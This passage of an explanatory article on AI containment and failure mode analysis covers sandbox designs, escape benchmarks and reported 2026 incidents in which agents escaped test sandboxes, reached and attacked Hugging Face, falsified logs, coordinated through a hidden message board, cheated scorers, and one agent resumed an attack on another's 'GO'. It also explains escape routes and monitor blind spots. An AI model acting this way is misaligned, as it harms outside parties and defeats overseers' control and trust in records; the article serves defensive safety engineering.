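# Containment and failure mode analysis in AI safety practice

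## What are containment and failure mode analysis?

Containment and failure mode analysis are two engineering practices that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use to prevent accidents and limit the damage they cause. Containment means limiting what an AI system can reach, change or send out, without relying on the system's good behaviour. Failure mode analysis means listing the ways a system can go wrong, with the causes and effects of each, both in advance and after an accident. Both practices are older than modern AI. Containment comes from computer security, and failure mode analysis comes from the reliability engineering of missiles, aircraft and spacecraft. Developers use them alongside alignment research, which deals with a model's aims and conduct, and robustness testing, which checks whether a model still behaves well in unusual or hostile conditions.

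### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program, usually trained on large amounts of data, that turns inputs such as a written question into outputs such as an answer. An AI agent is a model that works through many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or files. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, adds that an agent makes plans and adapts to uncertain outcomes with little or no human oversight. A person has to act on a chatbot's bad answer before it does much harm, but an agent acts on its own mistakes. The paper reports that in July 2025 an agent deleted a software company's entire codebase.

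Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a program that sorts customer records in the wrong order. The agent has to make the program pass a set of automatic tests, so it reads and edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, perhaps for hours. The developer does not want the agent's commands to run on a machine that also holds company mail, so the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where its actions take effect. The sandbox holds a copy of the program, the tests and a few tools. The developer also sets a network rule that lets the agent fetch only code libraries and public documentation, a monitor that records each command, and a way to stop the run and wipe the machine. The containment system consists of the sandbox and these three controls.

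Researchers use these terms more loosely. Bengio and colleagues apply "sandboxing" to any limit on how an agent can directly influence the world, which is close to containment as a whole. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" as synonyms.

A failure mode is a particular way in which a part or function can fail to do what it should. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), a standard that engineers well outside the military also adopted, separates the failure mode from its cause and its effect. In the example, the mode might be that the network rule lets through traffic it should block. The cause might be an exception that an engineer added while debugging and then forgot. The standard traces effects from the item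 itself to the level above it and finally to the whole system. Here the local effect is an open connection, and the end effect could be an agent changing a computer that belongs to somebody else.

"Hazard" has a wide and a narrow sense. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any source of risk, including a model's dangerous capabilities. Engineers who study whole systems often use it for a state of the system that leads to a loss under bad enough conditions, even if no part is broken. Suppose the copied program still contains a working password for the company's customer database, and the database is on the same server as the code libraries, which the agent is allowed to contact. The password and server work, and the network rule permits exactly what its author specified, but an agent looking for sample data could still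 log in and alter real records. A list of broken parts would omit this hazard, which the narrow sense of the word is meant to cover.

Alignment means that a model's aims and conduct are what its developers intend. Bengio and colleagues observe that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have, so alignment research in practice concentrates on behaviour. Robustness means that a system keeps behaving correctly under unusual or hostile inputs and conditions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, treats robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient. For example, an agent can reliably carry out a badly chosen instruction.

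### What each practice is for

An engineer responsible for containment asks what the agent could reach if it behaved badly. The answer should not depend on how well the model has been trained. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described confinement in ordinary software as a constraint that somebody imposes on a program while it runs, rather than an intrinsic property of the program. If the developer in the example replaces the model with another, the network rule still blocks the same traffic. But the rule has to be stronger for a model that is better at finding security flaws, because that model has more ways past it.

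An analyst of failure modes asks how things could go wrong, what would follow, and whether anybody would notice. Unlike the other three practices, this one has no subject matter of its own, so an analyst can apply it to the sandbox, the tests, the monitor, the model, or the person who reads the monitor's alerts. The analysis doesn't block anything itself, so its value depends entirely on what engineers change as a result. The Department of Defense acknowledged in its foreword that the greatest criticism of such analyses had been their limited use in improving designs, chiefly because they were done too late or in isolation from the design work.

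Alignment researchers study what the model is disposed to do. For example, they check whether the agent repairs the sorting code or finds some other way to make the tests pass, and whether it leaves alone a password that the task does not require. Robustness testers check whether behaviour that looks good continues when the model encounters a corrupted file, a contradictory error message or text written by an attacker.

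Containment is partly a stopgap for models whose alignment is still in doubt, but good alignment would not make it or the other measures redundant. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* argues that safety is a property of the system, and that unsafe behaviour can emerge from tools, memory and long chains of steps even when the underlying model is well aligned. For example, an agent with decent aims could mistake the customer database for test data. Containment also cannot ensure that the agent's work is sound, because the developer wants to run the repaired program on real machines outside the sandbox, where any faults in it will remain.

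### Four test cases

A network route left open by mistake is a containment failure from the moment the engineer forgets to close it, whether or not an agent ever uses it, because the developer is relying on a limit that does not exist. Failure mode analysis routinely covers this kind of error, including how anyone would find out about it. That is difficult here because an agent that never tries the route leaves no trace of the error. The Department of Defense used the term "undetectable failure" for a failure mode that no detection method would reveal to the operator. An analyst who applies that term to the open route has a good argument for a regular check that tries a forbidden address from inside the sandbox. Whether the agent then uses the route is a question of alignment.

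**A malicious instruction hidden in a web page.** While reading documentation on sorting, the agent opens a page where an attacker has planted an instruction to send the agent's files to an outside address. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is a robustness failure because the agent does its job on ordinary pages but fails on one that contains an attack. One could also call it an alignment failure, since no developer intends this behavior, but the aim came from the attacker, and the same model behaves as it should once the page is gone.

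Robustness work alone is a weak defence at present. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which participants found over 60,000 exploits against the safety guardrails of 19 AI systems in commercial use, though they also find that developers' efforts have made attacks much harder. Robustness and containment overlap in the example, where the agent obeys the planted order but cannot send the files because the network rule blocks traffic to the attacker's address. The protection is partial because, if the order had been to insert a flaw into the repaired program, the agent would have delivered the flaw by the permitted route.

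**A model that cheats on a test.** The agent leaves the sorting code broken and adds a few lines that recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers, so every test passes. This is reward hacking, which means earning a reward or score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe a documented case in which an AI system looked for weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work, wrote "let's hack", and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. They discuss it under specification, the job of defining what a system should do. The tests are partly to blame because a wrong program can pass them, and an analyst would record that as a failure mode of the tests. Alignment research deals with the model's disposition to exploit such tests.

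*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) defines containment as both stopping an AI from tampering with its environment without authorisation and keeping the observations made during a test trustworthy. By this definition, an agent that rewrites the test results has breached containment, even if it stayed inside its sandbox and sent no data out.

Their main illustration is a thought experiment about a highly capable AI that plays the video game Super Mario Brothers for the highest score. Human players have already used bugs in the game to run their own code and set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number its score field can hold. If the software that reads the score can represent larger numbers, the AI could score higher by breaking out of the game and into the computer running it. In the thought experiment, the AI escapes as a further way of cheating at the game,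 without any wish for freedom.

**Stolen model weights.** The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. If a thief breaks into the developer's storage and copies them, that is a breach of information security. The model has done nothing, so its alignment and robustness are not at issue. Containment in the strict sense does not cover the theft either, because it limits an AI system and the thief is a person. Failure mode analysis covers it only if the analysts count the storage as part of the system and allow for an adversary, which is the purpose of what Touzet and colleagues call threat modelling.

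Some controls serve both security and containment. Limits on who can read the weights, and on how much data can leave the building, hinder a thief and would also hinder an agent that tried to copy itself out. If an agent took the weights, the loss would count as a containment failure. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues listed self-copying among the subgoals that a wide range of highly capable AIs would be likely to adopt. Theft also affects all the other practices. Bengio and colleagues note that when developers publish a model's weights, users can trivially switch off outside safeguards such as content filters and modify the model as they please. A thief could do the same, and could run the model without the developers' sandbox or monitoring.

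### Where the practices come from

Failure mode analysis grew out of trouble with machines made of many parts. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, write that Germany's first ten V-1 missiles in the Second World War all failed, despite attempts to use high-quality parts. The mathematician Robert Lusser found the reason. If a system works only when every part works, and the parts fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs: R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ. A machine with a hundred parts that each work 99 times in 100 will work only about 37 times in 100. *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering* identifies the unreliable vacuum tube as the catalyst for the new discipline, and the 1957 report of AGREE, a US military advisory group on electronic equipment, as its foundation. Historians disagree about who devised failure mode and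 effects analysis (FMEA), the procedure that works upwards from each part's failure modes to their effects. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, dates it to 1949, the year of a US military procedure called MIL-P-1629. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993) credits the space agency NASA, but NASA did not exist until 1958, so the earlier date is more plausible. NASA certainly adapted the method for the Moon programme, in its *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966). The military standard of 1980 expressly excluded software, and Touzet and colleagues are among the researchers now working out how to apply FMEA and related methods to AI.

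The idea of containment comes from Lampson's work on how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it passed the data to no one. He listed ways the program might leak the data, including leaving files for its owner to collect, encoding information in the bill, and using "covert channels" such as deliberate changes in the machine's load, which another program can observe. Forbidding the program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but he judged that rule impractical. Writers on AI later applied the idea to programs that might themselves try to escape. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge thought that confinement would not work in the long run, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested tripwires, which are checks that shut an AI down when it appears to behave dangerously. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues returned to computer security,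 treating AI containment as a special case of handling untrusted code and setting out requirements that no available software fully met. A year later they conceded that containment was not a long-term solution, and recommended it as a tool for testing AI systems while researchers worked on models that would not need it.

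## What must a system that contains an AI do?

In 2016, Babcock and colleagues set out six requirements that serve both parts of their definition of containment, preventing tampering and keeping test results trustworthy. They start from an ideal in which an AI runs as a series of pure function calls, so that each step depends only on its stated inputs, changes nothing except its stated output, and gives the same result every time. On real computers, programs pick up stray data, leave files behind and affect one another through shared hardware. The requirements are meant to close these gaps, any of which a capable AI could exploit.

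Events at the AI developer OpenAI in mid-2026 illustrate most of them. The company was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Each task required an agent to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret string, known as the flag. In July some of the agents escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to cheat on the test.

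### The six requirements

A containment system must leave no unintended channels through which an AI could send data out or get outside help. Developers should know exactly what the AI can exchange data with and close every other route. An internet connection is the obvious example. Babcock and colleagues add radio interference, deleted files that remain in a disk's free space, and anything the AI can store in one test and read in the next. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software packages from an internal service that had one. OpenAI's technical report explains that the agents exploited flaws in that service to make it send requests for them. A channel can also be left open by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company told its Claude models they had no internet access,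 while a misconfiguration in a partner's test environment had left the connection open. Neither company knew until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs.

Log files and debugging tools must show accurately what the AI did. An AI that is trying to pass a test has a reason to tamper with the evidence, so it should have no direct control over the record. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and from the safety group Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of the OpenAI agents for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 7 per cent contained falsified entries, which showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases they found were small trials, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected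 the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI means a different set of records. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) lists corruption of the test apparatus as a threat alongside harm to the outside world. Under its rule, a claim that a system is ready for use is only as strong as the weakest evidence it needs.

The system also needs reliable checks while the AI runs, including tripwires, in case another safeguard fails unnoticed. The AI should be unable to remove a tripwire or study it in detail. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not have to stop, and it continued. Babcock and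 colleagues warned in their 2017 guidelines that developers might ignore or disable tripwires that seemed to give false alarms. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity that triggered a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Reproducibility means that researchers can run the AI again on the same inputs and get the same result, which lets them study behaviour they have seen only once. Any randomness should come from a recorded starting number, not from accidents such as which of two processes finishes first. METR's team could not rerun the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had encrypted it and blocked access to it. While investigating its own incidents, Anthropic at first took some encouragement from a Claude model that had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points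 in the transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs, so its stopping the first time may have been luck. These runs were fresh samples, and an exact repeat would not have shown this variation.

After each test, developers must be able to restore the hardware to a clean state, in case the AI has left something behind for a later run. The 2016 paper emphasizes firmware, the low-level software built into a device, because it survives when someone wipes the disk. At OpenAI, on 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage, and used it to regain administrator access. A reset earlier that month had failed for another reason. Engineers rebuilt the service, which erased a message board that agents had created there, but within days agents had set up a new board by a different method. OpenAI had trained their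 model while the old board was in use, and rebuilding the service could not remove anything the model had learned.

Finally, agents in separate tests must not be able to communicate when the tests run at the same time or on the same hardware. If they can, they may share answers and pool their efforts, and the score no longer measures what one agent can do. OpenAI intended its agents to work alone, but METR counted roughly 1,200 that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through the package service. The agents did not need to break in to send the first messages in May, because the service did not keep its users' activity apart and OpenAI had given many workloads the same login. METR judged that the group reached milestones a lone agent probably would not have, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the rest.

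### Why disconnecting the computer is not enough

Security engineers call a computer with no network connections "air-gapped". An air gap removes many unintended channels but does little for the other requirements. On a disconnected machine, an AI could still falsify logs, disable a tripwire, alter firmware or leave notes for the next test. Information may also cross the gap. Babcock and colleagues expected developers to create unintended connections while working around technical problems, and noted that an AI could signal to outsiders by varying its computation to change the radio waves its hardware gives off. Large models also run on many linked computers, so even a disconnected data centre contains a network.

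An air gap does a good deal to protect outsiders, but it does not protect the test results. If OpenAI had run ExploitGym in an air-gapped data centre, its agents would have had no route to Hugging Face. Anthropic likewise believes that its own incidents, four by its later count, would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. But agents behind an air gap could still have built a message board on a shared server and falsified their commands.

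### Light, medium and heavy containment

Stronger containment usually makes an AI slower, harder to develop or less useful, so Babcock and colleagues sort measures into three levels. Light containment takes about as much effort as adopting a software library. Examples in their 2017 guidelines include network firewalls and virtual machines (simulated computers inside real ones). They thought that even researchers who saw little danger would accept measures this convenient. Medium containment noticeably slows the AI or makes it harder to develop, but speed and development effort stay within the same order of magnitude. One example is live supervision from outside the system, which developers test with drills. Heavy containment severely limits the AI's usefulness. Under one proposal, the AI may answer only a few yes/no questions, and its answers are shuffled before anyone sees them, so that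 it cannot compose a message that might manipulate the reader.

The 2016 paper defines heavy containment by its cost, while the 2017 paper defines it by assurance, meaning that developers should have strong theoretical reasons to believe that no AI could get around the measure. A higher cost does not always bring more assurance. The guidelines list a data centre in a very inaccessible place as heavy containment, but remoteness would not protect against a falsified log.

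The authors expected competition to keep heavy containment out of use, because a developer who adopted it would fall behind. They also worried that if a secure system was too awkward to use, a researcher would break something important to get around a limit. In 2016 they thought light measures were enough for research at the time, though probably not for an AI that could improve itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes stricter isolation, wider monitoring and a pause in some training, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". That is at least medium containment by the 2016 definition, and OpenAI adopted much of it only after an accident.

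### What the 2017 guidelines add

The guidelines call for keeping some information from the AI. Deciding what to withhold is harder than in ordinary security work, where it is fairly clear which secrets need guarding, because an AI trying to escape might benefit from a manual for its own hardware, personal details about its researchers or a book on psychology. Babcock and colleagues thought withholding such material was feasible, because researchers control everything that a contained AI learns from. They also saw a conflict with alignment research, since an AI needs information about people to learn what they value, and the same information would help it manipulate them.

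Developers now train leading models on vast amounts of public text, so the models already contain much of this information. Developers can still guard information about the test. Once online, some of OpenAI's agents read the published paper and code for ExploitGym. The code helped them work out the flags, and the paper led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Many kept attacking Hugging Face because of this belief, although OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

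The guidelines also distinguish technical tripwires, which monitor how a program runs (such as whether an AI modifies its own code), from semantic ones, which monitor what the AI is thinking or planning (such as whether it plans to deceive its developers). In 2017 it was too early to design semantic tripwires, because nobody knew how future AIs would work. Today's models write out much of their reasoning as a chain of thought, and developers use other models to read it. OpenAI had such monitors but did not run them on the tests in question. It estimates that the current version of its monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

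Anthropic tested its monitors on an incident in which a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. The monitors that read the chain of thought after the event would have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the setting as a simulation. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this behaviour.

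The last addition is graceful degradation, so that one faulty part does not bring down the whole containment system. Babcock and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of mechanisms, since two of the same kind tend to share weaknesses, and adding detectors so that an AI that gets through one layer cannot keep its progress.

### What can be contained

Developers can limit which commands an agent may run, which files it may see and which tools it may call. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends explicit limits for each component, and warns that protection is incomplete if an agent can call a helper tool outside the sandbox. Such limits slow the agent down and, according to the survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025), can make it less usable. Developers can recover some of that speed and usability by allowing risky actions after a check. In OpenAI's coding product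 Codex, for example, a second model can review commands that need extra permissions and either block them or refer them to the user.

Limits on network traffic prevent an agent from installing a library, reading current documentation or using an online service, which is why OpenAI provided the package service. They can also make a task impossible. In May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open, and the agent responded by trying to break into the package service. The limits also make tests less realistic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, in which the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

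Credentials such as passwords and access keys determine what an agent can do on the systems it reaches. Without them, an agent cannot update a code repository or query a private database. Giving each agent a narrow credential for each task preserves most of its usefulness but makes more work for administrators. OpenAI's shared login avoided that work and also let the agents write to a common store. But a developer can withhold only its own credentials. The agents got into Hugging Face partly with working credentials they found exposed on the internet, and only a limit on network traffic could have kept the agents from reaching them.

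If an AI might persuade someone to help it, the system must limit the messages it can send to people. Babcock and colleagues suggest that nobody should hold a two-way conversation with an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence, and that above a higher level, people should handle even its log files with great care. Banning two-way conversation would remove nearly all the value of a chat assistant.

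Agents can divide a large job by messaging each other, and OpenAI trains its models to do this through an official tool that keeps communication within one task. A complete ban on messages would slow this work down. But agents may also take orders from one another. During the attack, one agent paused because it reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

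To stop an agent from copying out its own weights, a developer can encrypt them and restrict which people and programs may load them, but these measures slow everyone who needs the model for research. OpenAI's lockdown after July was an extreme case, because both its own researchers and METR's lost access to the model.

### A tool for testing, and the problem with the tests

Babcock and colleagues saw containment as a stopgap while researchers developed AIs with more robust properties, namely value learning and corrigibility. An AI with value learning learns what people value and acts to further it. A corrigible AI helps its creators find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist. An AI with both properties would not need containment, but Babcock and colleagues thought developers were very unlikely to get them right at the first attempt.

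The incidents of 2026 support the view that containment is not a lasting solution. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in the package service. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

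Containment has a circularity problem even when it is used for testing. Developers test a model because they do not yet know what it can do or will try, but they need to know both to decide how strong the containment must be. The tests that would show whether testing is safe may therefore be unsafe. Anthropic describes the same difficulty in practice. It runs such tests without its usual safeguards to measure what the model itself can do, and this is safe only if the containment holds.

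Developers can reduce the problem by leaving a margin. The 2016 paper calls for containment that would hold an AI significantly more intelligent than anticipated. Developers can also move in small steps and use what they learn from one model to judge the next, which the 2017 guidelines consider feasible if capabilities rise gradually. This did not protect Anthropic, which had seen milder forms of reckless behaviour in earlier models but got no warning from its pre-release checks that misalignment this severe was present.

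Making a test safer can also make it less informative. After the incidents, Anthropic simulated what had happened with Claude Mythos 5. That model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result implies for the real internet, where a direct test would risk the harm that containment is supposed to prevent.

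## What are sandboxes for AI agents built from, and how well do they hold?

An agent's sandbox runs on a real computer, called the host, and always shares at least the processor with it. Often it also shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and carries out requests from other programs. A flaw in anything shared may let the agent escape, so engineers rank sandboxes by how little they share. They rely little on direct tests. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark.

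### Five kinds of isolation

The lightest sandboxes run the agent's commands as ordinary processes on the host and have the kernel refuse certain requests from them. On Linux, a feature called Landlock limits which files and network ports a process can use, and another called seccomp limits which kinds of request it can make to the kernel. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that combines the two. The kernel enforces rules that a developer can fix in advance, such as which folder the agent may write to. A supervisor, which is a separate program outside the sandbox, makes decisions that depend on events, such as whether to allow a connection to a particular address. The tool adds about 5 milliseconds each time a command starts, which matters because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. But the agent still shares a kernel with the rest of the machine, and Sandlock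 is not meant to stop attacks that exploit kernel flaws.

Some agent tools rely on a list of forbidden commands instead. Rashidi describes a study, ShellSieve, that tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub and found 69 to 99 per cent of them fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. These lists check the text of a command but do not limit what a program can do once it is running, so they hardly count as sandboxes.

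A container gives a group of processes its own view of files, network connections and other processes, but the group still runs on the host's kernel. The container's isolation depends on that kernel, on the software that starts and manages containers, and on the settings, since one excessive privilege can give an agent free access to the host. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) cites a survey that lists over 200 weaknesses across these layers of software. It also cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which considers that containers alone generally don't provide a strong boundary.

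A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It handles most of the agent's requests itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the host's kernel. This slows the agent's requests, and some build tools have problems because the substitute does not imitate Linux perfectly. The substitute can also have its own flaws, and researchers have documented some in gVisor's network code, as Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues note in *Airlock* (2026).

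A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. The remaining barriers between the agent and the host are the hypervisor, which divides up the real hardware, and software that imitates devices such as disks and network cards. An ordinary virtual machine imitates many devices, any of which may contain flaws, while a microVM such as Amazon's Firecracker imitates very few. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, notes that Amazon runs its customers' code in Firecracker microVMs and that several commercial services for hosting agents also use microVMs. The drawback for a developer is mostly inconvenience, because the host's files, logins and network connections are not available inside the virtual machine until somebody sets them up.

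In all of these designs, the host can read and change whatever is in the sandbox. This is harmless unless the host is compromised, but an agent that takes over the host also controls any supervisor or log that the developer keeps there. In a hardware-isolated (or "confidential") virtual machine, the processor and its firmware keep the machine's memory private even from the host's operating system. Arm, AMD and Intel have each designed a version. Because this protects the machine's contents from the host, putting an agent inside one adds little to the agent's confinement. It is more useful for protecting the software that guards the agent.

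| Kind of isolation | What the agent's code shares with the host | What must work correctly | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process rules | The kernel | The kernel and the supervisor | About 6 ms |
| Container | The kernel | The kernel, the container software and its settings | About 300 ms |
| User-space kernel | A small part of the kernel | The substitute kernel and the parts of the host's kernel that it uses | About 200 ms |
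| MicroVM | The hypervisor and a few imitated devices | The hypervisor, the imitated devices and the processor | About 100 ms |
| Hardware-isolated virtual machine | The processor, with private memory | The processor and its firmware | No comparable figure |

The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng, and Wang works for the company that makes Sandlock. Even so, they report that a microVM starts faster than a container, so start-up time is a poor reason to choose a container, which is the weaker boundary.

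### Tests of containers

The most systematic measurements are of containers. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, released SandboxEscapeBench, a set of escape tasks built by Marchand and colleagues. The agent works in a container inside a virtual machine, and a file outside the container but within the virtual machine holds a secret string. The researchers tell the agent to escape the container and report the string. An agent that succeeds is still inside the virtual machine, which has no known vulnerabilities and separates it from the real host.

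Each of the 18 tasks in AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* contains a known weakness that the researchers planted. Four tasks concern orchestration, the software that manages containers in bulk. Eight concern the runtime, which starts and configures each container, and six concern the kernel. A security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long an experienced professional would need, and two more experts checked the ratings. Tasks at levels 1 and 2 would take less than half an hour, and the hardest would take one to two hours.

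Every model had five attempts at each task. In the first round, an attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 50 per cent of its attempts and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 49 per cent. The newer GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27 per cent and often gave up partway through. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded in 18 and 16 per cent.

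The large models usually escaped when the weakness was a bad setting, such as a container with far too many privileges. Most of those tasks were at levels 1 and 2. Documented flaws in the runtime and the kernel were harder to exploit, because the agent had to know about the flaw or carry out several steps in order. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts at level 3, and no model solved anything at levels 4 or 5.

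Within two months of publication, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once. Marchand and colleagues compare this with 56 per cent for Opus 4.5, which probably means that it solved 10 of the 18 tasks at least once, not that 56 per cent of its attempts succeeded. They gave the newer models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so part of the improvement may come from the larger budget. Mythos Preview failed 14 times, a success rate of about 84 per cent if it made the full 90 attempts. On the same assumption, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each succeeded in about two thirds of their attempts.

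Mythos Preview crashed the sandbox in all 14 of its failed escape attempts. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failed escape because in real use it would end the agent's run and attract attention. That is reasonable for a single supervised agent, but less reassuring for a developer who runs thousands of agents and restarts the crashed ones automatically.

Many of the first-round attempts cost around a dollar. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. A developer who tests a sandbox with short, cheap runs will therefore underestimate what an agent can do in a long one.

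These results do not show that a well-configured, fully updated container fails. The researchers had weakened each container on purpose, the agents knew that escape was the goal, and no monitor was watching them. The results do show that one wrong setting or late update can be enough, and such mistakes are easy to make. While the benchmark was in development, models found four ways out that its designers had not intended, and the designers were specialists building a test of exactly this ability. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default. (Docker is the most common container software.)

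### A test of virtual machines

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a less formal test by an engineer at the security company. The engineer asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to break out of the kind of virtual machine the engineer normally used as a sandbox, and counted three escapes.

Counting the first round as a success is generous, because the host froze before the model's attack had worked. That attack used a flaw in the host that researchers had disclosed a few weeks earlier. After the engineer installed the available updates, the model got out through flaws whose fixes had not reached that version of Linux. For the last round, the engineer rebuilt the virtual machine's software from the newest source code and removed unneeded features. The model worked for roughly 12 hours and escaped through a chain of four flaws, three of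 them previously unknown.

The same model failed to escape from Firecracker, but it froze the computer again by exploiting kernel flaws already fixed in the newest Linux code. The engineer thought it might have escaped with more time.

This was the work of one engineer using one model on one computer, which ran an old version of Linux with some processor protections switched off. But even one escape from up-to-date software shows that an ordinary virtual machine cannot be relied on to hold such a model. The Firecracker result supports a weaker conclusion, because the search was limited and may have missed a way out. It is consistent with the reasoning behind microVMs, which is that sharing less software leaves fewer flaws to find. Trail of Bits also recommends a Linux version that gets fixes quickly, a limit on how long an agent may run, and a fresh environment for each use.

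### One network request, step by step

However well a sandbox isolates an agent from its host, most agents still need network access, at least to reach the model, which usually runs on a provider's servers. The standard approach is to block all outbound traffic by default and permit a short list of exceptions.

Suppose the agent that repaired the sorting program now tries to upload its work to the company's code repository, which requires an access key. Abdollahi and colleagues explain how OpenShell, an agent runtime from the chip company Nvidia, handles this. Before the run, the developer lists the addresses the agent may contact and gives the real key to a supervisor outside the sandbox, while the agent receives a fake one. When the agent tries to open a connection, a small program inside the sandbox intercepts the attempt and forwards it to the supervisor, which is the only thing the sandbox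 can reach. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request against the developer's list, and blocks the request if the repository is not on it.

If the repository is on the list, the supervisor opens its own connection to it, replaces the fake key with the real one, sends the request and passes the reply back to the agent. The agent uploads its work without holding the real key, so a planted instruction cannot make it give that key away.

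An access check works only if the agent cannot tamper with it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* found that all four popular agents it examined enforce file access at the same privilege level at which they process input, so whoever takes over the input processing can also take over the check. SideKernel, Prasakis's microVM sandbox for Apple computers, avoids this problem for credentials by keeping the agent's login in a small program on the host.

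Filtering by a list of addresses is also imprecise. Wang and Zheng point out that an attacker's site may share an IP address with a legitimate one, so a careful policy has to check the web address and the type of request too. If the traffic is encrypted, the supervisor must be able to decrypt what the agent sends, which takes extra setup. A permitted site might also accidentally include the real key in its reply. Rashidi observes that every enforcement mechanism in the papers he reviewed relies on a person to write the policy correctly.

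### How a permitted service becomes a route out

A rule that blocks the agent's traffic does not block the traffic of the services the agent is allowed to use. If a flaw lets the agent choose what a service fetches, the agent can reach whatever that service can reach, and an engineer who checks only the agent's own connections will find nothing wrong. OpenAI calls this transitive access.

In OpenAI's case, an agent had already taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. The outbound network controls still stopped it until it went through the package service, which the network rule allowed as an exception.

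Sharing a package service among sandboxes increases the risk, because one flaw in the service exposes every sandbox that depends on it. Engineers therefore have to treat the service as part of the trusted computing base and check what it can reach, and what those systems can reach in turn. The safest package service holds copies of approved packages and has no internet connection, but an agent that needs anything else must wait for somebody to add it.

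The supervisor in the previous example is also a permitted service with an internet connection, and it reads requests the agent writes. A flaw in the supervisor would be just as serious.

### Airlock

Airlock, which Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft published in November 2026, is an attempt to build a supervisor that keeps working even if almost everything else goes wrong. It uses two hardware-isolated virtual machines. One runs the agent and its tools, and the other, called the Airlock machine, contains the supervisor, the policies, the real credentials and the log. The processor's firmware isolates the machines from each other and protects both from the host.

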